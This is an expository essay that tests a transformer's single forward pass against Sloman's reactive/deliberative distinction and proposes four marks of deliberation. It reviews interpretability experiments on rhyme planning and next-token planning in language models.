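# Reactive and Deliberative Mechanisms: Testing a Transformer's Forward Pass Against Four Marks of Deliberation

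## Reactive and deliberative mechanisms, and what a transformer does in one pass

Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science divide the mechanisms that control behaviour into reactive and deliberative ones. A reactive mechanism maps its present input and internal state to a response without first representing and evaluating options. A deliberative mechanism represents possible actions or states of affairs, evaluates them, and uses the evaluation to determine the response. The philosopher Aaron Sloman developed the distinction with animals, people and robots in mind. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, are hard to classify this way. A transformer produces each new piece of text through one forward pass, a fixed sequence of calculations, and it is far from obvious whether any part of that pass counts as deliberation. The answer depends partly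 on how deliberation is defined and partly on what the network computes internally.

### Sloman's three layers

Sloman uses "architecture" for the large-scale division of a system into parts with different functions. Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz (2005), in *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, recommend describing these divisions with the CogAff schema, a grid whose columns are perception, central processing and action, and whose rows are reactive, deliberative and "meta-management" mechanisms. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, called the nine boxes a crude first draft. Not every creature fills all of them, and he guesses that insects have only the reactive row.

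Blinking when something flies at your face is an everyday example of a reactive mechanism. Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, wrote that each response in such a mechanism happens automatically as soon as its conditions hold, unless another reactive mechanism blocks it. A reactive system can still be complex. Many circuits can run in parallel and damp one another's output, and an engineer could build it from neural networks, condition-action rules or plain wiring. But on Sloman's account, it cannot construct representations of several possible actions, evaluate them and choose among them before acting.

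Someone who hears that the trains are on strike and considers the bus and the bicycle before setting off is deliberating. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, placed "what if" reasoning, which is useful in unfamiliar situations, in the deliberative row of an architecture. An agent that must make K choices from N kinds of component faces roughly $N^K$ combinations, so six choices among ten kinds of step give a million plans. Trying them out in the world would be slow and sometimes fatal. Searching them internally requires a memory for temporary structures, such as rival plans that last long enough to be compared. In the 1996 paper, Sloman called this memory the core difference between a deliberative system and a purely reactive one.

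The third row monitors the other two and to some extent redirects them. A man who notices that he has spent an hour on one crossword clue and gives it up is using this layer. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, preferred the label "meta-management" because it suggests control as well as monitoring. He had conjectured in 1996 that many animals deliberate without this layer, so its absence from a network would not be evidence against deliberation.

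A task can move from deliberative to reactive control. A learner driver has to think about each gear change, but stops needing to with practice. Sloman suggested that the deliberative system passes its finished solution to the reactive one, which can then run it while the deliberative system works on something else. The driver's hand movements may be much the same before and after. More generally, Sloman wrote in 2004 that a trained or evolved system without deliberation can produce the behaviour of a deliberative one, but needs far more storage for special cases. A right answer is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism that produced it.

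### Two routes and a closed bridge

The following example is made up, and no experiment used it. Route A takes 10 minutes and route B takes 25. A closed bridge adds 30 minutes to route A. Which route is faster?

Someone who calculates the travel times gets 40 minutes for A and 25 for B, and answers B. A mechanism that follows the rule "closed, so pick the other" also answers B, without estimating either time. If the closure adds only 10 minutes, route A takes 20 minutes and is faster than B, but the rule still picks B.

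A slightly better rule, "closed, with a delay of more than 15 minutes, so pick the other", passes that test. It is right for every delay as long as the ordinary times stay at 10 and 25, but it fails when they change. Its designer could keep adding cases. If each of the three numbers can be any whole number of minutes from 1 to 60, a table with one entry per case needs 216,000 entries, while a mechanism that adds and compares needs no table. Varying the numbers is therefore a much better test than asking once. But even a perfect record over varied numbers doesn't show how the network gets its answers, and finding that out requires looking inside it.

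### From prompt to next token

When a language model is given the text of the illustration, ending in "The faster route is", and asked for the next word, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A learned table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length $d$ is the same for every token. Some models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream holds one vector per token, and every later part of the network takes these vectors as input and adds to them.

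Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the pass as a series of such additions. The network has $L$ layers, and each layer has two parts, an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Then

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

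Modern models also rescale the vector before each sublayer, which keeps training stable.

Because every update is a sum, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the sublayers contributed. A later sublayer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite, so *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) slightly overstates the case in taking this to ensure that information survives as it accumulates. But the residual stream is the only channel through which components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a proposition. If a pass computes that route A now takes 40 minutes, and a later layer uses that figure, the figure reached that layer through the stream.

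Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head has learned matrices that turn the vector at each position into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ fixes how much of the value at $j$ the head brings over to $i$:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O .$$

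Here $d_h$ is the length of the query vector, and $W_O$ is another learned matrix, which turns the result into a vector of length $d$. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. In the route prompt, a head at the last word might have a query that matches the key at "closed". It would then copy information about the closure to the place where the answer has to appear.

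Because $j \le i$, a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. When the network processes the "10" in "Route A takes 10 minutes", it can't yet use any information about the bridge, which comes later in the text. Any adjustment to A's time has to happen at the "30" or after it.

The feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second learned matrix: $\text{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}}) W_{\text{out}}$. Ferrando and colleagues report an influential interpretation of this as memory lookup, in which each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ detects a pattern and the corresponding row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is what the sublayer adds when that pattern is present. On this interpretation, a single feed-forward sublayer comes close to a textbook reactive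 rule, and could implement one such as "closed, so pick the other".

Heads within one layer cannot use each other's results, but a later layer can use an earlier one's. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the basic case, in which a second-layer head takes a first-layer head's output as input. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has only two attention layers. Its computation splits into four paths: one straight from input to output, one through each layer alone, and one through both. Only the path through both contains a serial step, a computation that has to wait for the result of another. For example, if a network adds 10 and 30 and then compares the sum with 25, the comparison is a serial step. GPT-3 has 96 layers, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), so it has room for many serial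 steps, but not an unlimited number.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(x_n^{L} W_U).$$

The program that runs the model then samples a token from this distribution or takes the most probable one, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes. Every pass ends by ranking the whole vocabulary, whatever mechanism produced the scores, so the ranking alone is not evidence of deliberation.

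Each operation in the forward pass runs as soon as its input is ready and in a fixed order, which resembles Sloman's automatic triggering, but on Sloman's account deliberative processes can be built from reactive parts. He wrote in 1996 that the processes that create, compare and select temporary structures may run on more primitive reactive parts, with the difference that those parts operate on an internal world. In 2002 he held that all three of his layers ultimately consist of reactive mechanisms. Similarly, a chess program considers alternative moves although no transistor in the machine does. Whether the pass deliberates therefore depends on whether the computation that the matrix multiplications carry out includes representing and weighing options, which cannot be determined from the list of operations alone.

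### What counts as one pass

The test applies to a single forward pass, which is everything the network computes between the prompt and the scores for the next token. In the route example, the pass ends with the scores for "A" and "B" as the first word of the answer.

Activations, the internal numbers a network computes on a given input, count as part of the pass even when they are stored from earlier. When a model generates text one token at a time, the software usually keeps the keys and values from earlier positions instead of recomputing them, and heads at the newest position use the stored copies. Attention only runs backwards, so a new token at the end changes nothing at earlier positions, and the stored numbers match what a fresh run over the whole text would give, up to rounding. Work done at earlier positions therefore counts too. For example, A's new total may already exist at the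 "30", before the text reaches the question. The stored values give the last position more to draw on without lengthening the chain of serial steps. A head in layer 20 receives what layer 19 left at earlier positions, so no chain inside the pass runs through more than $L$ layers, however long the prompt is.

In chain of thought, by contrast, the model writes out intermediate text, such as "Route A now takes 40 minutes", before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so a result that took all the layers to compute is fed through all of them again. An answer that follows fifty tokens of such text has taken about fifty extra passes, and any deliberation may lie in the text and the loop. A correct answer to the route question reached this way therefore doesn't show whether a single pass can deliberate. The same is true when the prompt already contains the model's own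 written reasoning, because the stored activations would then bring in the results of earlier passes.

### Reading an activation and changing it

Researchers who look inside a pass collect two kinds of evidence. The first concerns decodable information, meaning information that an outside observer can extract from activations. Researchers usually test for it with a probe. They run the model on many versions of the route prompt, record the vector at one layer and position, and fit a simple formula that predicts, say, route A's adjusted time from that vector. If the formula also works on prompts not used in the fitting, A's adjusted time is decodable at that layer and position.

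This is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompt contains the 10 and the 30, and addition is a linear operation, so even a linear probe can predict 40 from a vector that merely carries both numbers forward. In that case, the probe would have done the sum rather than the network. A successful probe also doesn't show that any later layer uses the information.

Intervention deals with the second problem. The experimenter changes an activation in mid-pass, lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the model answers B to the original prompt, where A takes 40 minutes, and answers A to the version with the 10-minute delay, where A takes 20. The experimenter copies one vector from the second run into the same place in the first. If the answer flips from B to A, the network uses something in that vector. Because the vector comes from a real run, it is at least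 one the network produces in ordinary use.

Even then, the flip does not show what the vector encodes. It might encode "A takes 20 minutes" or simply "answer A", which a cue rule could have produced. A third prompt can separate these possibilities. In it, B takes 15 minutes and A still takes 40, so the right answer is B, and we copy in the same vector from the 10-minute-delay run. The answer should stay B if the vector encodes A's time, since 20 minutes is still longer than 15, but flip to A if it encodes the verdict. An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, since another component may carry the same information and compensate for the change.

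Sloman's contrast suggests four marks of deliberation, features that count as evidence that a mechanism deliberates. Whether any of them is necessary or sufficient is a matter of argument. In the route example they would require the following:

- Representing hypothetical alternatives: the pass holds an estimate for each journey before anyone has made it, 40 minutes for A with the bridge closed and 25 for B.
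- Comparing and selecting: the two estimates determine the answer, so that an intervention which pushes A's below B's turns the answer from B to A.
- Binding values to variables: the 40 belongs to A and the 25 to B, and exchanging the links while keeping the numbers exchanges the answer.
- A reusable workspace: a limited store holds the estimates where many different processes can use them, and takes new contents when the question moves on to other routes.

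## Where the line has been drawn, and four marks of deliberation

The contrast behind the four marks is one of several that researchers use, and "reactive" alone has at least four meanings. Andronache and Scheutz list them in *Contention Scheduling*, a paper on how robots select actions. "Reactive" can mean stateless (the mechanism keeps no trace of earlier inputs), fast, non-representational (nothing inside the mechanism stands for anything outside it), or simply non-deliberative. They warn that the exact reading matters a great deal for theory. A transformer, for example, counts as reactive on some readings and not on others, even before anyone has looked inside it.

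### The rival definitions

In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman rejected the stateless reading of "reactive" because it makes the word nearly useless. A system without internal state cannot learn or change its goals, and even the simplest organisms do more than that. On his wider reading, a reactive mechanism can sense and alter its own internal state as well as its surroundings, but it cannot represent past or future situations that it isn't sensing, or sequences of possible actions. He wrote that the vast majority of organisms have only reactive mechanisms in this sense.

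Sloman's examples of reactive mechanisms include systems that run feed-forward neural networks, in which information passes from input to output without looping back. This list shouldn't settle whether a transformer's forward pass is reactive, even though the pass is feed-forward. Sloman was writing seven years before the first transformer, and he offered these networks as examples of systems that can't represent what they don't sense. If a feed-forward network turns out to represent things it doesn't sense, it was a bad example, and his definition doesn't need to change.

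Symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit symbols and rules, set a more specific standard. Under one definition from the 1990s, an agent is deliberative if it has an explicit model of the world written in symbols and decides what to do by logical reasoning, or something close to it, over those symbols.

Psychologists have their own version of the line. In 2013 Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defined Type 2 thinking, which popular accounts describe as slow and effortful, by two features. It uses working memory, the small store in which people hold a phone number while they dial it, and it allows decoupling from the here and now, so that a person can suppose something without believing it. Type 2 thinking is often slow, but slowness isn't part of the definition.

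Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, classified computations instead of whole systems. A step is content-specific when it gives good results only because of what its inputs and outputs stand for. Someone who moves straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" takes a content-specific step, which doesn't help them reason about parrots. A step is non-content-specific when it works whatever its inputs represent. A reasoner can conclude that Abe flies from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow", and the same step works for robins.

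Almost any machine follows uniform rules at some level. Each unit in a neural network multiplies, sums and applies the same function whatever the topic. Shea therefore applies his distinction only to patterns of activation across a layer, which he takes to be the network's representations. At that level, he argues, the steps in a basic deep network are typically content-specific, which makes such networks a good model of tasks people do without deliberate reasoning. He is more cautious about transformers. He cites evidence that some of their components do fairly general work, such as attending to the object of a sentence, and treats the question as empirical. He does not offer the distinction as a definition of deliberation, and the thermostat example below shows why it would make a poor one.

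### Proto-deliberative and fully deliberative systems

A threat can trigger an urge to fight and an urge to flee at the same time. In a winner-takes-all network, each response has an activation that rises with its triggers, and the response with the highest activation controls the behaviour. This closely resembles choosing, but the network need not represent what would happen if the animal fought or fled. Sloman calls such systems proto-deliberative and classes them as a special kind of reactive system. He thinks they are probably common in insects and in many vertebrates. He objects to researchers who call them deliberative, because the shared label obscures important differences in design.

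Andronache and Scheutz show that competition between activations can select an action without checking whether it still serves the goal. They analyse contention scheduling, a psychological model of routine action in which "schemas" for jobs such as adding milk compete for control. A schema's activation depends on the schemas above it, its surroundings, its rivals, itself and random noise. If an agent making coffee spills the milk, no signal travels from the failed pouring back up to the larger goal, so the agent carries on with the remaining steps although it can no longer reach that goal. The model includes a supervisory system that could step in, but Andronache and Scheutz point out that someone would have to specify how.

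Full deliberation requires much more than this. Sloman set out the requirements in a 2006 working note, *Requirements for a Fully Deliberative Architecture*, which he still described as unpublished in 2010. The list below is a reconstruction from his published papers, and the note may divide the requirements differently.

- The system builds representations of possible actions, explanations or predictions, and its sensors do not simply trigger them.
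- These representations vary in structure as well as content. One plan may have two steps and another nine.
- A memory keeps rival candidates available while the system works on them.
- The system compares the candidates and can describe how they differ.
- It selects one, perhaps only after a complex comparison, and can store it for later use.
- It keeps a supposition from having the effects of a belief.

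Describing how options differ takes more than selecting one of them, which is all a winner-takes-all network does. Someone who compares the bus with the bicycle can explain that the bus is drier and the bicycle cheaper, and can use that knowledge tomorrow when the weather changes.

The last item on the list is closer to a design proposal than a strict requirement. In 2008 Sloman described "encapsulated" modes of representation, which block the normal uses of a piece of information, so that a person can think through missing the last train without setting off on foot. He presented encapsulation as one way to design a system that plans and reasons about what might have been.

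### Four hard cases

None of the following cases involves weighing up options, yet several of the definitions put some of them on the deliberative side.

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is colder than its setting. A delivery robot remembers which corridors it found blocked and turns away from them, but never works out a route. A winner-takes-all network selects either fighting or fleeing. A chess master glances at a board and sees a strong move at once. In the table, "yes" means that the definition counts the case as deliberative, or at least as not reactive.

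| Definition | Thermostat | Robot with memory | Winner-takes-all network | Chess master's glance | One forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a state | No | Yes | Depends on the wiring | No | No |
| Is slow | No | No | No | No | Depends on the hardware |
| Has representations | Yes, on a broad view | Yes | Yes, on a broad view | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons logically over a symbolic model | No | Yes, if it stores facts as symbols | No | No | No, on a strict reading |
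| Uses working memory and decoupling | No | No | No | No | Open |
| Computes in a non-content-specific way | Yes | Yes | Only in picking the maximum | Mostly no | Open |
| Meets Sloman's requirements | No | No | No | No | Open |

The stateless reading depends heavily on what counts as input. A forward pass is stateless because, with the weights fixed, its scores depend only on the tokens in the prompt. But the delivery robot is also stateless if its full record of blocked corridors counts as part of its input. The thermostat is a less clear case than the table suggests, because many real ones wait until the room is slightly warmer than the setting before they switch off, and that takes one bit of memory.

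Speed is an even worse guide to deliberation. A forward pass takes a fraction of a second on a fast chip and far longer on an old laptop, though the computation is the same. Speed doesn't track deliberation in people either. A person can compare two prices in under a second and spend a whole afternoon acting on a bad habit.

A transformer easily qualifies as having representations. Shea counts the pattern of activation in each layer of a deep network as one. Sloman goes further and grants "semantic competence" to every control system that acquires and uses information, including thermostats. So having representations does not separate deliberative systems from reactive ones, and we have to ask what a system represents.

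A transformer fails the symbolic definition just as easily, because its designers give it vectors of numbers and no store of logical sentences. But the definition is too strict about format, since deliberation doesn't require logic. A person who compares two routes on a mental map is deliberating, and Sloman lists maps and pictures alongside logic among the forms that information can take. The definition is also too lax about what a system does with its model. It would count the delivery robot as deliberative if the robot stored "corridor 3 is blocked" as a symbolic fact and matched rules against it.

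Shea's distinction is limited as a test of deliberation. The thermostat computes in a non-content-specific way, because it compares any reading with any setting by one procedure, yet nobody would call it deliberative. Evans and Stanovich's definition and Sloman's requirements both exclude all four hard cases and leave open whether the forward pass is deliberative, but they can give different results in other cases. A novelist imagining a scene uses working memory and decoupling without choosing between actions, so the imagining can count as Type 2 thinking even if it involves no comparison of the kind Sloman requires.

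### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

A behavioural test has a finite set of questions $X$. Let $f(x)$ be the answer a careful person would give to question $x$. Whatever $f$ is, a machine could look up each answer in a table of all the pairs $(x, f(x))$, without representing any options or comparing anything. It would give the same answers as the person, so no score on $X$ could distinguish them.

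People also underestimate what simple mechanisms can do without any table. Sloman recalled being surprised to read that a purely reactive robot heading for a visible target would be helpless if an obstacle got in its way, because he had spent years teaching students how such robots go round obstacles.

A table is limited by its size. Shea notes that it needs a line for every possible input, and that the number of lines grows exponentially with the length of the input. He gives the example of an animal that should turn left at a lone pine because it saw nearly ripe fruit elsewhere days ago. If the right action depends on the last eight things the animal saw, and each could have been any of ten, the table needs 100 million lines.

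Robotics researchers argued over this in the 1980s. Marcel Schoppers proposed universal plans, which fix in advance what a robot should do in every situation it might meet on the way to a goal, so the robot only has to recognise its situation and act. Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that such plans would be far too large. If 20 yes/no facts describe a situation, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible situations. With 40 facts there are about 1.1 trillion.

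A cleverer format does not solve the problem in general. For a single yes/no decision that depends on 20 yes/no facts, there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible policies, since each of the 1,048,576 situations can have either answer. There are far fewer short descriptions than policies, so almost all of these policies need a description of about a million bits.

The replies to Ginsberg relied on the fact that almost nobody wants an arbitrary policy. Useful policies have regularities that a short rule can exploit. Schoppers argued that a universal plan need not list situations individually, because one rule can cover a large class of them. David Chapman replied with a reactive program that stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, a kind of task that Ginsberg had raised as a difficulty. The program attended to the few blocks that mattered at the time instead of looking up an entry for each arrangement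 of blocks.

These replies are a convincing defence of reactive robots. They also mean that the size argument can't establish deliberation, because it rules out a lookup table but not a compact reactive rule.

A look-up table is easy to rule out for language models. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{94}$ forms, while GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, according to Shea. He also notes that a deep network as a whole does not work like a look-up table, because later layers can reuse an early result many times. But no test contains $10^{94}$ questions, and a network could handle large families of prompts with one crude rule for each. A strong score on varied prompts, combined with limited storage, therefore shows only that the network has found some regularity, which could still be a patchwork of thresholds.

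The most efficient way to avoid using a lookup table is to break a calculation into steps. Suppose a journey has ten legs, each lasting a whole number of minutes from 1 to 60. A table listing the total time for every combination needs $60^{10}$ lines, about $6 \times 10^{17}$. A mechanism that can add two numbers needs only nine additions. Shea reports a general version of this point from the cognitive scientists Gallistel and King, that a function of many arguments can be broken down into functions of two arguments, with the output of one becoming an input to the next. This requires an adder that accepts any numbers it is given and something that holds the running total between additions.

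### What each mark adds, and what can pass for it

Two of the marks, representing alternatives and comparing them, come from the distinction between proto-deliberative and fully deliberative systems. The other two, binding and a reusable workspace, relate more to the difference between a lookup table and a general procedure, because a general procedure must put each value in the right place and store intermediate results.

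Whether a mark is necessary or sufficient depends partly on whether the term is everyday "deliberation" or the technical "fully deliberative". In 2002 Sloman argued that our ordinary concepts of mind are cluster concepts. Each is associated with a bundle of features, but no fixed set of those features settles every case. If everyday "deliberation" is a cluster concept, none of the marks is strictly necessary or sufficient for it. "Fully deliberative" has firmer requirements.

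**Hypothetical alternatives.** This mark separates a mechanism that estimates what would happen under each option from one that only has competing tendencies to act. In the route example, an activation that rises with the word "closed" and favours B does not estimate how long B takes, although on many prompts it leads to the same answer as such an estimate would. If the prompt already contains "taking A would need 40 minutes", a network that carries the 40 forward has copied an estimate rather than made one.

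Sloman's definition makes this mark necessary for full deliberation, and Evans and Stanovich include decoupling in their definition of Type 2 thinking. Neither account makes the mark sufficient for a considered choice. The encapsulated representations Sloman describes are also useful for telling stories, which may involve no decision.

**Comparing and selecting.** This mark adds the requirement that the estimates determine the response. Even a simple mechanism can select. A thermostat compares a reading with a setting, and the softmax at the end of every forward pass gives one token the highest probability.

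The winner-takes-all network is harder to distinguish from a deliberative system. If each route's activation exactly tracked the minutes that the route would save, the competition between activations would be a comparison of estimates, and calling it proto-deliberative would look like a quibble. On Sloman's account, the network still couldn't describe the differences between candidates or handle candidates that are themselves sequences of steps. He holds that comparison and choice are necessary for full deliberation, but choice can't be sufficient, since proto-deliberative systems also select.

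One mark of deliberation is binding values to variables, which lets a system use one procedure for any pair of routes and any times. A network could imitate this with a dedicated unit for each fact, such as "A takes 40 minutes" or "B takes 25 minutes". Two routes and 60 possible times would need only 120 such units, but those units could not handle a third route or a journey of 61 minutes.

Binding has the weakest claim to be a mark of deliberation in particular. Shea reports that many researchers regard it as a key attribute of classical computers, which is a claim about computation and not about deciding. He argues that general computation doesn't even need variables. In a family tree drawn with portraits, a line can join any parent to any child, although each portrait shows one particular person. (Binding in the broad sense, a link that a system can look up, change and recombine, covers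 the portraits as well.)

General computation is not sufficient for deliberation either. Shea's example is model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how good each action is in each state, without representing what the action leads to. Outside neural networks, such systems usually store these values explicitly and update them all with one general formula. Shea treats reasoning with a model of what actions cause as a further step, which may require non-content-specific computation but doesn't follow from it.

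**A reusable workspace.** Estimates that disappear after one process uses them can't contribute to a longer comparison. Sloman makes a similar point about introspection. A program that checks whether two registers hold the same value uses information about its own state, but that information is gone after the check. Comparing what happens at different times requires a lasting, explicit record. He says planning also requires special architectural support for building, manipulating and comparing hypothetical representations. Evans and Stanovich likewise make working memory a defining feature of Type 2 thinking.

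A system can have memory without having a workspace. The delivery robot, for example, has a memory but does not deliberate. Shea makes the same point about certain recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in as input. They hold a temporary memory of the past but treat it as one more content-specific input. A transformer's design does not guarantee that its residual stream is a workspace either. All the layers share the stream, but a workspace needs a limited set of contents that many different processes use and that the network can replace.

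A network could hold an estimate for each route, bind each estimate to the correct route, keep both where every later layer can read them, and still base its answer on the word "closed". Only the mark of comparing and selecting rules this out, because it requires the estimates to determine the answer, so it matters more than the other three.

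## Representing hypothetical alternatives

An internal state represents a hypothetical alternative when it stands for an option or outcome that is not actual, and the system neither takes it as fact nor acts on it immediately. A traveller who works out that route A would take 40 minutes with the bridge closed has such a state. She hasn't made that journey, and the estimate leads her to take route B instead.

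### Probabilities, planned words and predicted outcomes

A forward pass contains several things that resemble this, and studies of "planning" in language models don't always keep them apart.

Every forward pass produces a probability distribution over next tokens, whatever its mechanism, so the distribution alone doesn't show that a network represents hypothetical alternatives. After "The faster route is", a network might give "B" a probability of 0.7 and "A" 0.3, but these probabilities don't specify how long either route takes.

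A representation of a future output is an activation that stands for a word the model has not yet written but will write several tokens later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line. The activation may represent nothing beyond the word itself, just as a person can intend to say "B" without knowing how long option B takes.

This mark requires representing what each option would lead to, such as 40 minutes for A and 25 for B. In chess, the outcome might be the move that becomes possible after the opponent replies. Representing a planned word satisfies the mark only in part, because it represents an option without its outcome.

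Representing a single target isn't enough to count as considering alternatives. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 represents a temperature the room doesn't have, but nobody thinks it is considering alternatives. So in each experiment below, it matters whether the network represents several options at once and whether later computation uses them, since an observer may be able to decode options that the network doesn't use.

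### The rhyme before the line

The best-known evidence comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce this line by starting with a sensible phrase about hunger and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or by choosing "rabbit" first and writing towards it.

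To find out which, they trained a second network of 30 million features to imitate the model's feed-forward sublayers. A feature is a unit that is inactive on most inputs and often has a meaning people can recognise. One, for example, is active on the word "green" in many contexts. By tracing which features increase the activity of which others, they sketched how the model reached its answer, then tested the sketch by intervening in the original model.

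The sketch suggested that the model plans its rhymes. At the line break, before the model writes any of the second line, the "it" at the end of the first line activates features for the sound, and these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit", with different words leading up to it. When they suppressed the features for both words and injected the "green" feature from another poem at the line break, "green" became the likely ending. The same change at other tokens had no effect.

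The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a", and this helped produce the "like" in the middle of the line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One published success, after a "rabbit" injection, ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature partly represents the animal as well as the word.

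The model clearly used this information. It also had two candidates active, "rabbit" and "habit". "Rabbit" is the target the line is already heading toward, rather like the thermostat's setting. "Habit" is more interesting because it is present without directing the line, and takes over when "rabbit" is removed. However, the experiment doesn't show that the model represents what the line would be like if it ended in "habit". Two words being active at once, with one winning, also fits Sloman's description of a proto-deliberative system. The next mark concerns how a network settles between candidates.

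The method's limits restrict how far the result extends. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed planning in the other poems or the model does not always plan. They also report that their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. They suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its ordinary value, which may put the network in a state it never enters in normal operation.

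### Decodable at the line break, used somewhere else

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, avoided that last problem by copying vectors from real runs. They tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word of the second line from the vector at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. These probes did far better than probes that looked eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break also predicted the rhyme more accurately than probes at the next position. In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

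Ma and Rui then took the vector at the line break from a run whose first line had a different rhyme and put it into the original run. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at layer 33 switched the second line to the other rhyme in 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer. Those two models did switch when Ma and Rui replaced the vector at the last word of the first line, so later positions apparently get the rhyme from that word. The rhyme could be decoded at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma used it there. Ma and Rui suggest that in the other two, the line break may pick up information about the rhyme simply because it attends strongly to the word before it, whether or not anything reads that information later.

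In Gemma-3-27B, they traced the effect to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry information from the last word to the line break. Changing only these five heads, through the path from the last word, switched the rhyme 57% of the time. But the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. The experiment also changed a rhyme sound, which limits how the line can end but isn't a list of candidate endings, so the result shows one constraint in use rather than several options.

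Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, covered more ground, with 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn a couplet that rhymes on "-ing" into one that rhymes on "-ight", they computed

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ing}}),$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is the average vector at one layer and one position over 85 first lines with that rhyme. They added $s$ to the residual stream at a single token. At the last word of the first line, this changed the rhyme in every model. That sounds like universal planning, and Maar and colleagues describe it so, but I would be careful here: the change usually worked in the lower layers, where it comes close to editing the prompt. If the vector at "wing" now resembles the vector at "light", a model that only looks back at the end of the line will rhyme with "light" too. A strong effect at the line break appeared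 only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which for the second model agrees with Ma and Rui.

Their regeneration test is more informative. They took a second line that the model had written, removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model finish what remained. In every model, the new last word had the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the remaining words had made that rhyme more likely.

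Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, got a less favourable result with Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any more likely than the original words did. In most of these couplets, the network seems to retrieve the rhyme only near the end of the second line, when features for "near the end of a line" direct attention back to the first line.

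The two results are compatible if the planning covers only a few words. To beat chance in the regeneration test, a line needs only an ending that suits the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen did find occasional features that prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", and in Gemma2 9B Maar and colleagues found two heads that carry the rhyme forward but usually matter only towards the end of the line. (A separate 2026 experiment that swapped a planned rhyme inside a model bears on the shared workspace, and comes up there.)

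### From "accountant" to "an" in one pass

The network takes several passes to produce a rhyme. It forms the state at the line break during one pass, and later passes use the stored result. Hanna and Ameisen also studied a smaller task that fits into a single pass. After the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an", because "accountant" follows it. To choose "an" over the much more common "a", the pass must use some information about a noun that is not yet in the text.

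Under one definition, planning requires an internal state that causes both a later word and the earlier words that suit it. Being able to decode the later word from the state is not enough. A probe could perfectly predict the future tokens of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but that model plans nothing. Similarly, a state for "Austin" may be active in the middle of "The capital of Texas is", but the model would write "is" with or without that state.

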